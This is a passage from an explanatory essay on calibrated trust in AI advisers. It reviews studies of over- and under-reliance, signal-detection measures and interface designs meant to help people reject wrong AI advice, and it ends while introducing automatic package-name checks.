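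This preference is an error if the only aim is to stay alive. To justify it, a person would have to count a death caused by the safety device as at least 100 times as bad as any other death (2% ≤ 1% + 100 × 0.01%). Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defend the preference against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. In later work, they argue that such betrayals also cause emotional distress and damage the social order, and that a rational person may accept a slightly higher risk of death to prevent these harms.

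The damage is real, but a factor of 100 is hard to defend, and one person's choice of car has little effect on the social order. People also abandon the preference rather easily. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) found that participants chose the safer option more often when they saw the risks visually or decided for somebody else. People who would choose the safer alarm for a friend probably have no good reason to refuse it for themselves.

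Betrayal aversion may be more useful between people. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, a study of games in which one player trusts another with money, having betrayal-averse players in the game made the trusted players more likely to return the favor. An air bag's manufacturer can also respond to people's feelings about betrayal. Holding the manufacturer liable would preserve much of this benefit without anyone having to buy the more dangerous car.

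None of these experiments compared a protector's mistake with a person's own. The air bag experiment compared harm from the device with harm from other causes, and *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) compared risks that depended on another person with risks that depended on chance. People might judge their own mistakes more harshly than bad luck, since they can blame themselves. The experiments therefore don't show that people would rather suffer two accidents they caused themselves than one caused by a navigation system.

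Not everyone is betrayal averse. In Aimone and colleagues' money game with 56 students, 45 percent demanded better odds when a person might betray them than when chance decided, but 32 percent did the opposite. Still, the preference is common enough to matter for public health. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a survey experiment with 888 US residents, found that more than a third were betrayal averse and that this lowered their stated acceptance of vaccines by 8 to 26 percent.

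## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the intermediary can do. The people who turned down the safer air bag knew exactly how often it would fail, but users of a map or an AI assistant rarely know its failure rate, so they can easily trust it more or less than it deserves.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineering researchers Lee and See. They define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something, such as a colleague or a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is called distrust.

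Lee and See also ask how finely trust varies. If a driver trusts a ten-year-old map almost as much as a current one, their trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in quality makes little difference to it. Trust can also be specific to a function, as when a driver believes a map's street names but doubts its bridge clearances. It can be specific to a moment too, as it would have been if the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had trusted their GPS less from the minute its antenna cable came loose.

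### Average reliability and single answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice and 75 are right. Users who expect about three-quarters of its advice to be right have calibrated overall trust, even if they don't know which 25 pieces are wrong. Case-by-case calibration is much harder, because it requires users to trust the 75 right pieces and distrust the 25 wrong ones.

Overall calibration helps people decide whether to use an adviser and how much effort to spend checking it. If an adviser is right 75 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and users can't tell its good advice from bad, they will get the most answers right by following all of its advice rather than 75 percent of it.

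How often people follow advice is also a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI system that is right 66.7 percent of the time and a person who follows 66.7 percent of its recommendations. That person could be right every time by rejecting only the wrong recommendations, or right only 33.3 percent of the time by rejecting only correct ones.

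### What researchers measure

The simplest way to study trust is to ask people about it, but their answers only roughly predict what they do, as Skitka's students showed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated trust and intention to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it.

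Measuring behavior alone can also hide differences between users who rely on the same wrong advice. A developer who searches the registry for an invented package, finds an attacker's version and installs it has tried to verify the name and failed. Another developer may install the same package without checking. Only the second would benefit from a reminder to check. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish reliance from skepticism and verification, and attempted verification from successful verification. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism.

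Most definitions of appropriate reliance compare what a person does with whether the advice was right:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

This table doesn't show what the person would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's initial answer agrees with the advice. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong initial answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct initial answer despite wrong advice.

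Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Ten used the simpler definition, ten used the one based on initial answers, and two used a third, based on whether the AI's influence helps or harms the decision. Asking for an initial answer also has drawbacks. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, people may cling to an answer they have already given, and outside experiments they often see the advice first.

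### A higher score without better judgment

Suppose someone follows 80 of the assistant's 100 pieces of advice, choosing them at random. On average, they follow 60 of the 75 right ones and reject five of the 25 wrong ones, so they score 65 on appropriate reliance. If they follow 90 at random instead, their score rises to 70:

| | Right advice followed, of 75 | Wrong advice rejected, of 25 | Score out of 100 |
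|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80 at random | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Follows 90 at random | 67.5 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Follows 80 with some judgment | 70 | 15 | 85 |

The score rose by five points, but the person got no better at recognizing errors and rejected half as many of them. Following all the advice would raise the score to 75 without any judgment. The person in the last row follows as much advice as the person in the first, but scores 20 points higher by better choosing which advice to follow.

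Researchers could disagree about whether the person in the first row relies on the assistant too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria in use. Under one, reliance is excessive when people accept advice more often than it is right. This person meets that criterion, accepting advice 80 percent of the time when it is right 75 percent of the time. Under another, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which this person doesn't do.

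Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can produce contradictions. The person in the first row accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones, so most of their errors count as over-reliance. But if they cannot tell which advice is wrong, they would do better by following more of it.

To avoid this, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They divide the shortfall into loss from following advice too often or too rarely, and loss from choosing the wrong advice to follow. If nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, the ideal decision-maker follows all the advice and scores 75, so the person who scored 65 lost ten points by following too little. If the screen showed clear signs of error, part of the loss would come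 from failing to use them. Information about the assistant's accuracy might help in the first situation, while in the second the person needs a reason to look at the screen more carefully.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well people can tell a signal from noise, separately from how readily they report a signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model how people take advice.

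In Berger's model, the hit rate is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Two formulas turn these rates into measures of discrimination (d′) and response bias (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

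People who follow advice at random have equal hit and false alarm rates, so their d′ is zero no matter how often they follow it. If they follow 90 percent of the advice instead of 80 percent, only c changes, from −0.84 to −1.28. The person in the last row of the table, who followed 70 of the 75 right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, has a d′ of about 1.75.

Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people adopted its advice 34 percent of the time when the advice was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they mostly stuck to their own answers.

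The physicians who compared their answers with a language model's did somewhat better. Their rates of 64 and 35 percent give a d′ of about 0.7 and almost no bias either way. So people don't always follow AI advice too readily, and those who are poor at telling good advice from bad can rely on it too much or too little.

A simplified version of Berger's model shows when following more advice blindly helps. Suppose a person is right with probability h and the adviser with probability a, and their errors are independent. The person keeps any answer on which they agree, and otherwise follows the adviser at random with probability f. Then:

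accuracy = h + f × (a − h)

If the person is right 65 percent of the time and the adviser 77 percent, raising f, the share of advice the person follows, from 20 to 50 percent increases accuracy from 67.4 to 71 percent. If the adviser is less accurate than the person, the same change reduces accuracy. So an interface that improves decisions in a trial with a good adviser may worsen them with a bad one, if its only effect is that people follow more advice.

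Conversely, similar accuracy can hide a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people using different kinds of decision support were about equally accurate, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Expertise did not prevent this shift.

### The used-car experiment

A preregistered experiment on used-car prices shows that a rise in appropriate reliance can mislead. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professionals. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75 percent of the time. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers.

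The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
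| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance rose by about five points from the simplest display to the fullest. Participants followed right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Their d′ rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, following it more often helped them more than it hurt.

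All four groups scored well below the 75 percent they would have achieved by accepting every AI verdict. When participants overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to replace a right verdict with a wrong one as to correct an error. Any display that made the AI more persuasive could therefore have improved their scores a lot.

Showing the separate verdicts had no visible effect when they disagreed, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to help most then, by warning people to look harder. When the verdicts agreed, showing them reassured participants and reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25 percent. This agreement was worthless as evidence, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they might share its errors even outside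 the experiment.

The higher score isn't evidence of better judgment, though the experiment can't rule out a small improvement in participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong, since only a quarter of the advice was wrong. Participants weren't told whether their decisions were right, so they had no chance to learn which signs to trust. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some participants who accepted a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone.

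### When an attacker chooses the errors

Overall calibration is a reasonable goal when errors are accidental and cause similar harm. It gives little protection against an attacker, who can make one error far more harmful without changing how often the adviser errs.

Suppose an assistant gives a developer 100 package names, of which 96 are right and four are invented. The developer knows this rate, so their overall trust is perfectly calibrated. Each right name saves ten minutes, and each invented name wastes ten because the installation fails. The developer saves a net 920 minutes by following all the advice.

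Now suppose an attacker registers one of the four invented names, and the developer loses a 40-hour working week by installing that package. The assistant's accuracy and the calibration of the developer's trust haven't changed, but a developer who follows all the advice now loses 1,470 minutes overall (960 saved, 30 wasted on failed installations and 2,400 lost to the attack).

The example's rate of one attack for every four invented names is far higher than the one in 2,282 that Churilov confirmed. The example shows only that someone can have an accurate belief about the error rate without knowing how much harm the errors will cause.

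The 96 percent figure is also irrelevant once a developer has followed the assistant to the attacker's package, because everyone who gets there that way has received wrong advice. Trusting all of the assistant's suggestions less is a poor defense. A developer who ignored a random half of them would halve the expected loss from the attack but also lose half of the time saved.

More specific trust would help somewhat, for example if a developer learned that the assistant is reliable about famous packages and unreliable about obscure ones. But past experience is a weak guide when an attacker registers a package name that was harmless the day before. The assistant hasn't changed, so the developer would need to notice the change in the registry to keep their trust calibrated from moment to moment.

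Discrimination that is good on average can still fail to prevent serious harm. If the developer relies on failed installations to detect invented names, they will reject three of the four wrong names in the example but miss the fourth, because the attacker has made it install normally. On a test that counted every error equally, the developer would score 75 percent, although the error they missed was the only one that did serious harm.

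### If users could spot every error

One objection to making case-by-case discrimination the goal is that people who could always tell whether advice was right would seem to know the answer already, so they wouldn't need an adviser. This is almost literally true for yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether a car is overpriced, anyone who knows that "yes" is wrong also knows that the answer is "no".

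But checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. Finding a way through can require a long search, but if an AI system highlights a path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Checking a proposed coloring only requires looking at each connection.

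The advantage can be one-sided, since a highlighted path that crosses a wall is a bad answer but doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. Some advice can't be checked this way at all. If an AI system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a list of the factors it weighed may explain the prediction without showing whether it is right. Fok and Weld think most tasks in this research are more like predicting reoffending than solving a maze, so the objection is a serious one for those tasks.

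Imperfect discrimination is also useful, and the adviser can supply some of it. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate AI system can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better indicates when it is wrong. Suppose one assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and sounds equally sure of every answer. Another answers only 75 correctly but expresses doubt about 30 of its answers, including 20 of its 25 errors. A user who looks up those 30 answers elsewhere will be left with five errors, compared with 20 from the first assistant.

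Package names fall between the maze and the defendant in how easily they can be checked, because a developer can inspect a package's record but an attacker can fake parts of it. Still, if checking each of the 100 packages for one minute exposed the malicious one, the developer would spend 100 minutes to avoid losing 2,400.

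## Which interface designs help people reject wrong advice

Spending a minute checking each of 100 packages is worthwhile if one of them is malicious, but few people will do it every day. Designers have therefore looked for ways to make people check more, or to point them to the answers that most need checking.

A design that only makes people more suspicious of all advice will also lead them to reject correct advice. A design should improve people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (measured by d′), so we need to compare its effects on both.

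### General warnings

ChatGPT displays a reminder that it can make mistakes. Such reminders are meant to lower people's confidence in the adviser enough that they check its answers.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. Students switched 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent of the time without it.

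The experiment can't show whether the warning helped students tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. The students also rarely switched diagnoses, so the warning could have prevented only a few switches. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used advice that was clearly right or wrong. They asked 400 US participants to answer two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, read advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was right.

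Some participants saw the advice unmodified. Others saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or rewritten to argue for an answer without stating it. These are the results for the LSAT questions when a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
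| Unmodified | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

All three designs reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed, but only the disclaimer did not also reduce the share of right advice they followed. d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, was about 0.7 with the disclaimer and about 0.26 with unmodified advice. This is the best evidence that a general warning can help people make that distinction.

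This is still weak evidence, because the result is based on two questions and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) in an experiment that tested three designs on two tasks. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers, and it had no clear benefit on the jars. Bo and colleagues also point out that people learn to ignore a warning they see constantly. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times, whereas a regular user of an AI assistant may see a disclaimer thousands of times.

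Warnings can also change people's general opinion of AI without changing how they use a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Of the designs they reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. The "Verify" prompts in Skitka's flight simulator had no significant effect either.

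### Explanations and sources

Language models usually give reasons for their answers. Reasons could help a user spot a bad answer, but they could also make it more convincing.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

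| Response from the model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

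Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as in Mishra's experiment on used cars. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, raising d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, from about −0.33 to 0.15. Even so, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants who had sources but didn't open any answered correctly 24.2 percent of the time. Those who opened a source did better, but still answered correctly only 37.0 percent of the time. They may also have been more careful to begin with, since participants chose for themselves whether to click.

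The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. AI systems sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. A caller who checks a planted phone number may find it on a hacked university website. In these cases a link could make the wrong answer more believable.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw sources alone, and accepted right answers most often when the sources came with an explanation. Based on the figures in the table, adding the explanation would produce more correct decisions overall if the model were right more than about 57 percent of the time. An operator who wanted the highest average accuracy would therefore usually include the explanation, while one worried about a few very harmful errors might leave it out.

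Explanations can also reveal an error by contradicting themselves. One of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the figures it included put the share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the explanations for right answers did. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. The contradictory and consistent explanations came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

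Drawing on a set of experiments, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking substantially easier, which could be why some explanations help and others don't.

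They tested this by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the real one. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, half also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. It also raised participants' overall accuracy in the largest mazes, so they were not just rejecting more suggestions. A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but took much more work to follow. The written list did no better than no explanation.

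This fits Kim's results fairly well. A link to a source makes a fact easier to check, while a fluent paragraph supporting the answer mostly gives the reader more to believe. But the maze is an unusually favorable case, because every wrong path crossed a visible wall. An explanation of why a nonexistent package suits a project may have no such visible flaw.

### Stated uncertainty

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people identify the wrong ones. An assistant could help more by expressing doubt about particular answers, provided those answers are more likely to be wrong.

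A 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, listed by Blanchard and colleagues, compared first-person and impersonal expressions of uncertainty on medical questions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports that wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to over-rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Designers therefore can't assume that every expression of doubt will reduce over-reliance.

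Wording also can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones unless it expresses more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If an assistant began every answer with "I'm not sure", the phrase would be another general warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe a more promising approach, in which Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and brought their estimates of the model's accuracy closer to its actual accuracy.

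Highlighting words to which the model had given a low probability worked less well. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants who saw these words in red or pink followed wrong advice on the LSAT questions less often, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often, and d′ rose only slightly, to about 0.36. They also spent longer on the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

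Part of the difficulty is that a model's confidence in a word differs from its confidence in a claim. A model may split its probability between two equally good phrasings of a true statement, or assign high probability to a false name. Models often repeat the same invented package name when given the same prompt, so highlighting based on word confidence might miss many invented names.

People's confidence is also not a very good guide to whether they were right to follow or reject advice. Across all versions of Bo's LSAT advice, participants' confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to follow it than when they made the right one. The disclaimer was a partial exception, because participants who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

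### Descriptions of where a system fails

An interface can also show people which kinds of questions a system handles badly. For example, a coding assistant might come with a note that it is reliable about well-known packages but often invents names for obscure ones.

Suppose a coding assistant recommends 80 famous packages, of which two are wrong, and 20 obscure ones, of which ten are wrong. A warning that 12 percent of its recommendations are wrong doesn't help a developer decide which to check. If the warning adds that errors are more common among obscure packages, the developer can find ten of the 12 errors by checking only those 20.

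In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested descriptions of an AI system's behavior in three experiments, each on a different kind of task. The descriptions significantly improved the accuracy of people working with the AI. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people both detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately, which suggests that people did more than reject advice more often.

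These results are encouraging, but the experiments are from 2023, and in 2026 Blanchard and colleagues still considered the evidence for such targeted information limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared how carefully people check different categories of content. Targeted information is also hard to provide in practice, because somebody has to discover where a system fails before they can describe it. General-purpose assistants answer questions on almost every subject, and a description may become outdated when the company replaces the model.

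A description can also make people less careful about everything it doesn't mention. In the example, the developer who checks only obscure packages would miss the two errors among the famous ones. An attacker who knew what the note said would do best to exploit those two errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think about a question before they see the AI's answer. They are meant to interrupt the habit of accepting the AI's answer automatically and to give people an opinion of their own to compare it with.

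The standard experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the system was unsure. Of the other participants, some had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The researchers analyzed results from 199 people.

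| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions made people follow wrong suggestions a quarter less often. But participants still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI, and their accuracy across all questions barely changed.

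Participants must therefore have followed fewer of the right suggestions too. Three-quarters of the suggestions were right, so the averages imply that participants followed about 72 percent of the right ones when they saw them immediately and about 67 percent with a forcing function. The drop was larger for wrong suggestions, so participants probably became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, with d′ rising from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Their decisions weren't noticeably better overall because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. The forcing functions could have been worthwhile if the errors had been more frequent or more harmful.

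The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether committing to an answer has any effect beyond that of having to wait. Displaying the AI's confidence did not do significantly better than the plain explanation.

Participants found the system more complex with a forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues also divided them by how much they enjoyed demanding thought. Those who enjoyed it more benefited most, following 57 percent of the wrong suggestions instead of 77 percent, but they also trusted and liked the system significantly less. Among the others, the drop from 50 to 37 percent was not statistically significant, and they did not trust or like the system any less. A company might hesitate to adopt a forcing function because the people it helps most may be the most annoyed by it.

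Bo tested the same idea more recently with a language model, leaving the answer out of its advice. On the LSAT questions, this reduced how often participants followed wrong advice from 56 to 37 percent, with a smaller and statistically uncertain drop for right advice. On the jars, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Counting any move towards the advice as following it, the share of bad advice they followed fell from 85 to 57 percent and the share of good advice fell from 91 to 67 percent. They relied less on the advice but were no better at telling good from bad. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as participants who saw it unmodified.

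All of Bo's participants, including those who saw unmodified advice, answered alone first. On the LSAT questions, they still followed more than half of the wrong advice that differed from their own answer, so forming an opinion first evidently offers little protection when the question is hard. Their accuracy rose from 36.0 percent before the advice to 46.1 percent after it. It would have reached 62.1 percent if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it.

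Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler interface for writing tasks that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a test with four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were borrowing. The test did not examine whether they would reject wrong advice.

### A traffic light for each case

A signal attached to each piece of advice could spare people from judging which answers need checking. Qazi and colleagues, who had found in 2025 that planted errors misled physicians trained in AI, tested such a signal in a 2026 randomized trial. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of them. The tested design added the model's benchmark score and a traffic light, derived from three models, that indicated how far to trust the advice on each case. The physicians' scores rose by 7.6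 points.

This is a substantial gain, and the physicians were using a recent model. Only the traffic light can help a physician choose between right and wrong advice in a given case. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, though it can improve overall calibration. Because the physicians received both together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 7.6-point gain. The overall score also combines errors avoided with right advice accepted, and either could have raised it.

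The light is another intermediary, and it will sometimes be wrong. A red light on a correct diagnosis may lead a physician to discard it. A green light on wrong advice may be worse than no light, because it signals that checking is unnecessary. Mishra's car buyers were similarly reassured when they could see that the AI's two verdicts agreed, and they rejected less of its wrong advice.

Suppose that physicians without a light reject 40 percent of wrong advice. With a light, they reject 70 percent of the wrong advice marked red but only 20 percent of the wrong advice marked green. (These numbers are illustrative, and leave out amber.) The overall effect depends on how many of the errors the light marks red:

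| Errors marked red | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% |
| 40% | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% |

In this example, physicians are worse off with a light that catches fewer than 40 percent of the errors than with no light. Even the best light in the table halves their chance of noticing the errors it misses.

A light based on other models is most likely to miss the errors those models share. It could perform very well in a trial and less well in practice if researchers inserted the trial's errors. The advising model wouldn't normally make those errors, so other models may recognize them easily. Natural errors may be harder to catch because models often fail on the same questions.

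The problem is greater when somebody tries to exploit the errors. If a coding assistant had a traffic light based on agreement among Churilov's five models, it might well show green for the package names that all five invented, which are the ones an attacker would most like to register. A light based on an independent record instead of other models would not have this weakness.

### The effort of correcting an error

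People who reject advice they suspect is wrong have to find an alternative. A developer has to find another package, and a driver has to plan a new route. In their experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues also tested whether this extra work discourages people from rejecting errors.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, with a suggested figure for each table, and judged whether each one was right. Half of the experimental groups only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct ones. Participants who had to enter corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones.

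However, they also rejected fewer of the correct figures, and their accuracy did not fall. It was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who had nothing to enter, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so accepting more of them at random would have lowered accuracy. The extra work seems to have discouraged many mistaken corrections as well as good ones.

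One table may explain part of this. Its suggested figure was right, but recognizing that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly. Participants who wanted to reject the figure and had to replace it may have looked for a better one, failed to find it, and changed their minds. So requiring a correction can reduce careless rejection, even though it is a poor way to encourage people to report errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people look for errors and others fix them.

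The bonus did not improve accuracy, but it was only £0.75 and went only to the top tenth of participants. Participants whose first three suggestions from the system were all wrong also did no better on later ones than participants whose first three were all right.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Incentives and layout are unlikely to help much when people don't know what a right answer would look like.

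### The designs compared

The figures in this table compare advice presented using each design with similar advice presented without it. They come from different tasks with different error rates, so readers can't use them to rank the designs precisely.

| Design | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | LSAT: followed 44% instead of 56%; no clear benefit on the jars | LSAT: followed 71% instead of 66%, not significant | Little time, but people may learn to ignore it |
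| Written explanation | Accepted 83% instead of 78% | Accepted 78% instead of 67% | Makes wrong answers more convincing |
| Explanation that is easy to check | Followed less in large mazes only | Overall accuracy rose in large mazes | Works only where errors are visible |
| Links to accurate sources | Accepted 68% instead of 78% | Accepted 73% instead of 67% | About 10 to 30 seconds per question |
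| Stated uncertainty | Followed less, depending on the wording | Depends on whether the doubt falls mainly on wrong answers | Requires a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy |
| Highlighted uncertain words | LSAT: followed 38% instead of 56% | LSAT: followed 52% instead of 66%, not significant | More time and lower ratings |
| Description of where the system fails | More errors detected | Appropriate reliance and overall accuracy improved | Somebody must find the weak areas and keep the description current |
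| Answer only implied | LSAT: followed 37% instead of 56% | LSAT: followed 58% instead of 66%, not significant | Up to nearly twice the relative time |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for the advice | Followed 48% instead of 64% | Followed about 67% instead of 72%, estimated from averages | Up to 30 seconds, and a system that feels more complex |
| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Overall score rose 7.6 points, with wrong and right advice combined | Included in the same score | False reassurance when the light is wrong |
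| Required correction | Accepted more | Rejected less | Extra work for each error flagged |

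## Checks that do not rely on the user's attention

Even with the best of these interfaces, people accepted a lot of wrong advice, and no interface can help when an agent installs a package whose name nobody reads. Automatic checks can run before an answer reaches the user or an agent acts on it. They are well suited to errors that look right, because software can compare a package name with a registry's records whether or not the name looks suspicious.

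Suppose a Python developer asks an assistant how to read data in Protocol Buffers, a format developed by Google. The right package is protobuf, but the assistant is about to recommend google-protobuf, which isn't on PyPI. Software could stop this mistake while the model is writing, when the answer is finished, during installation, or when the package's code runs.

### While the model is writing

A language model writes by choosing one short piece of text, called a token, at a time. *PackMonitor* describes a system of the same name that detects an install command and then blocks every token that can't lead to a package name on an approved list. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete one from the list. The system does not restrict the rest of the answer.

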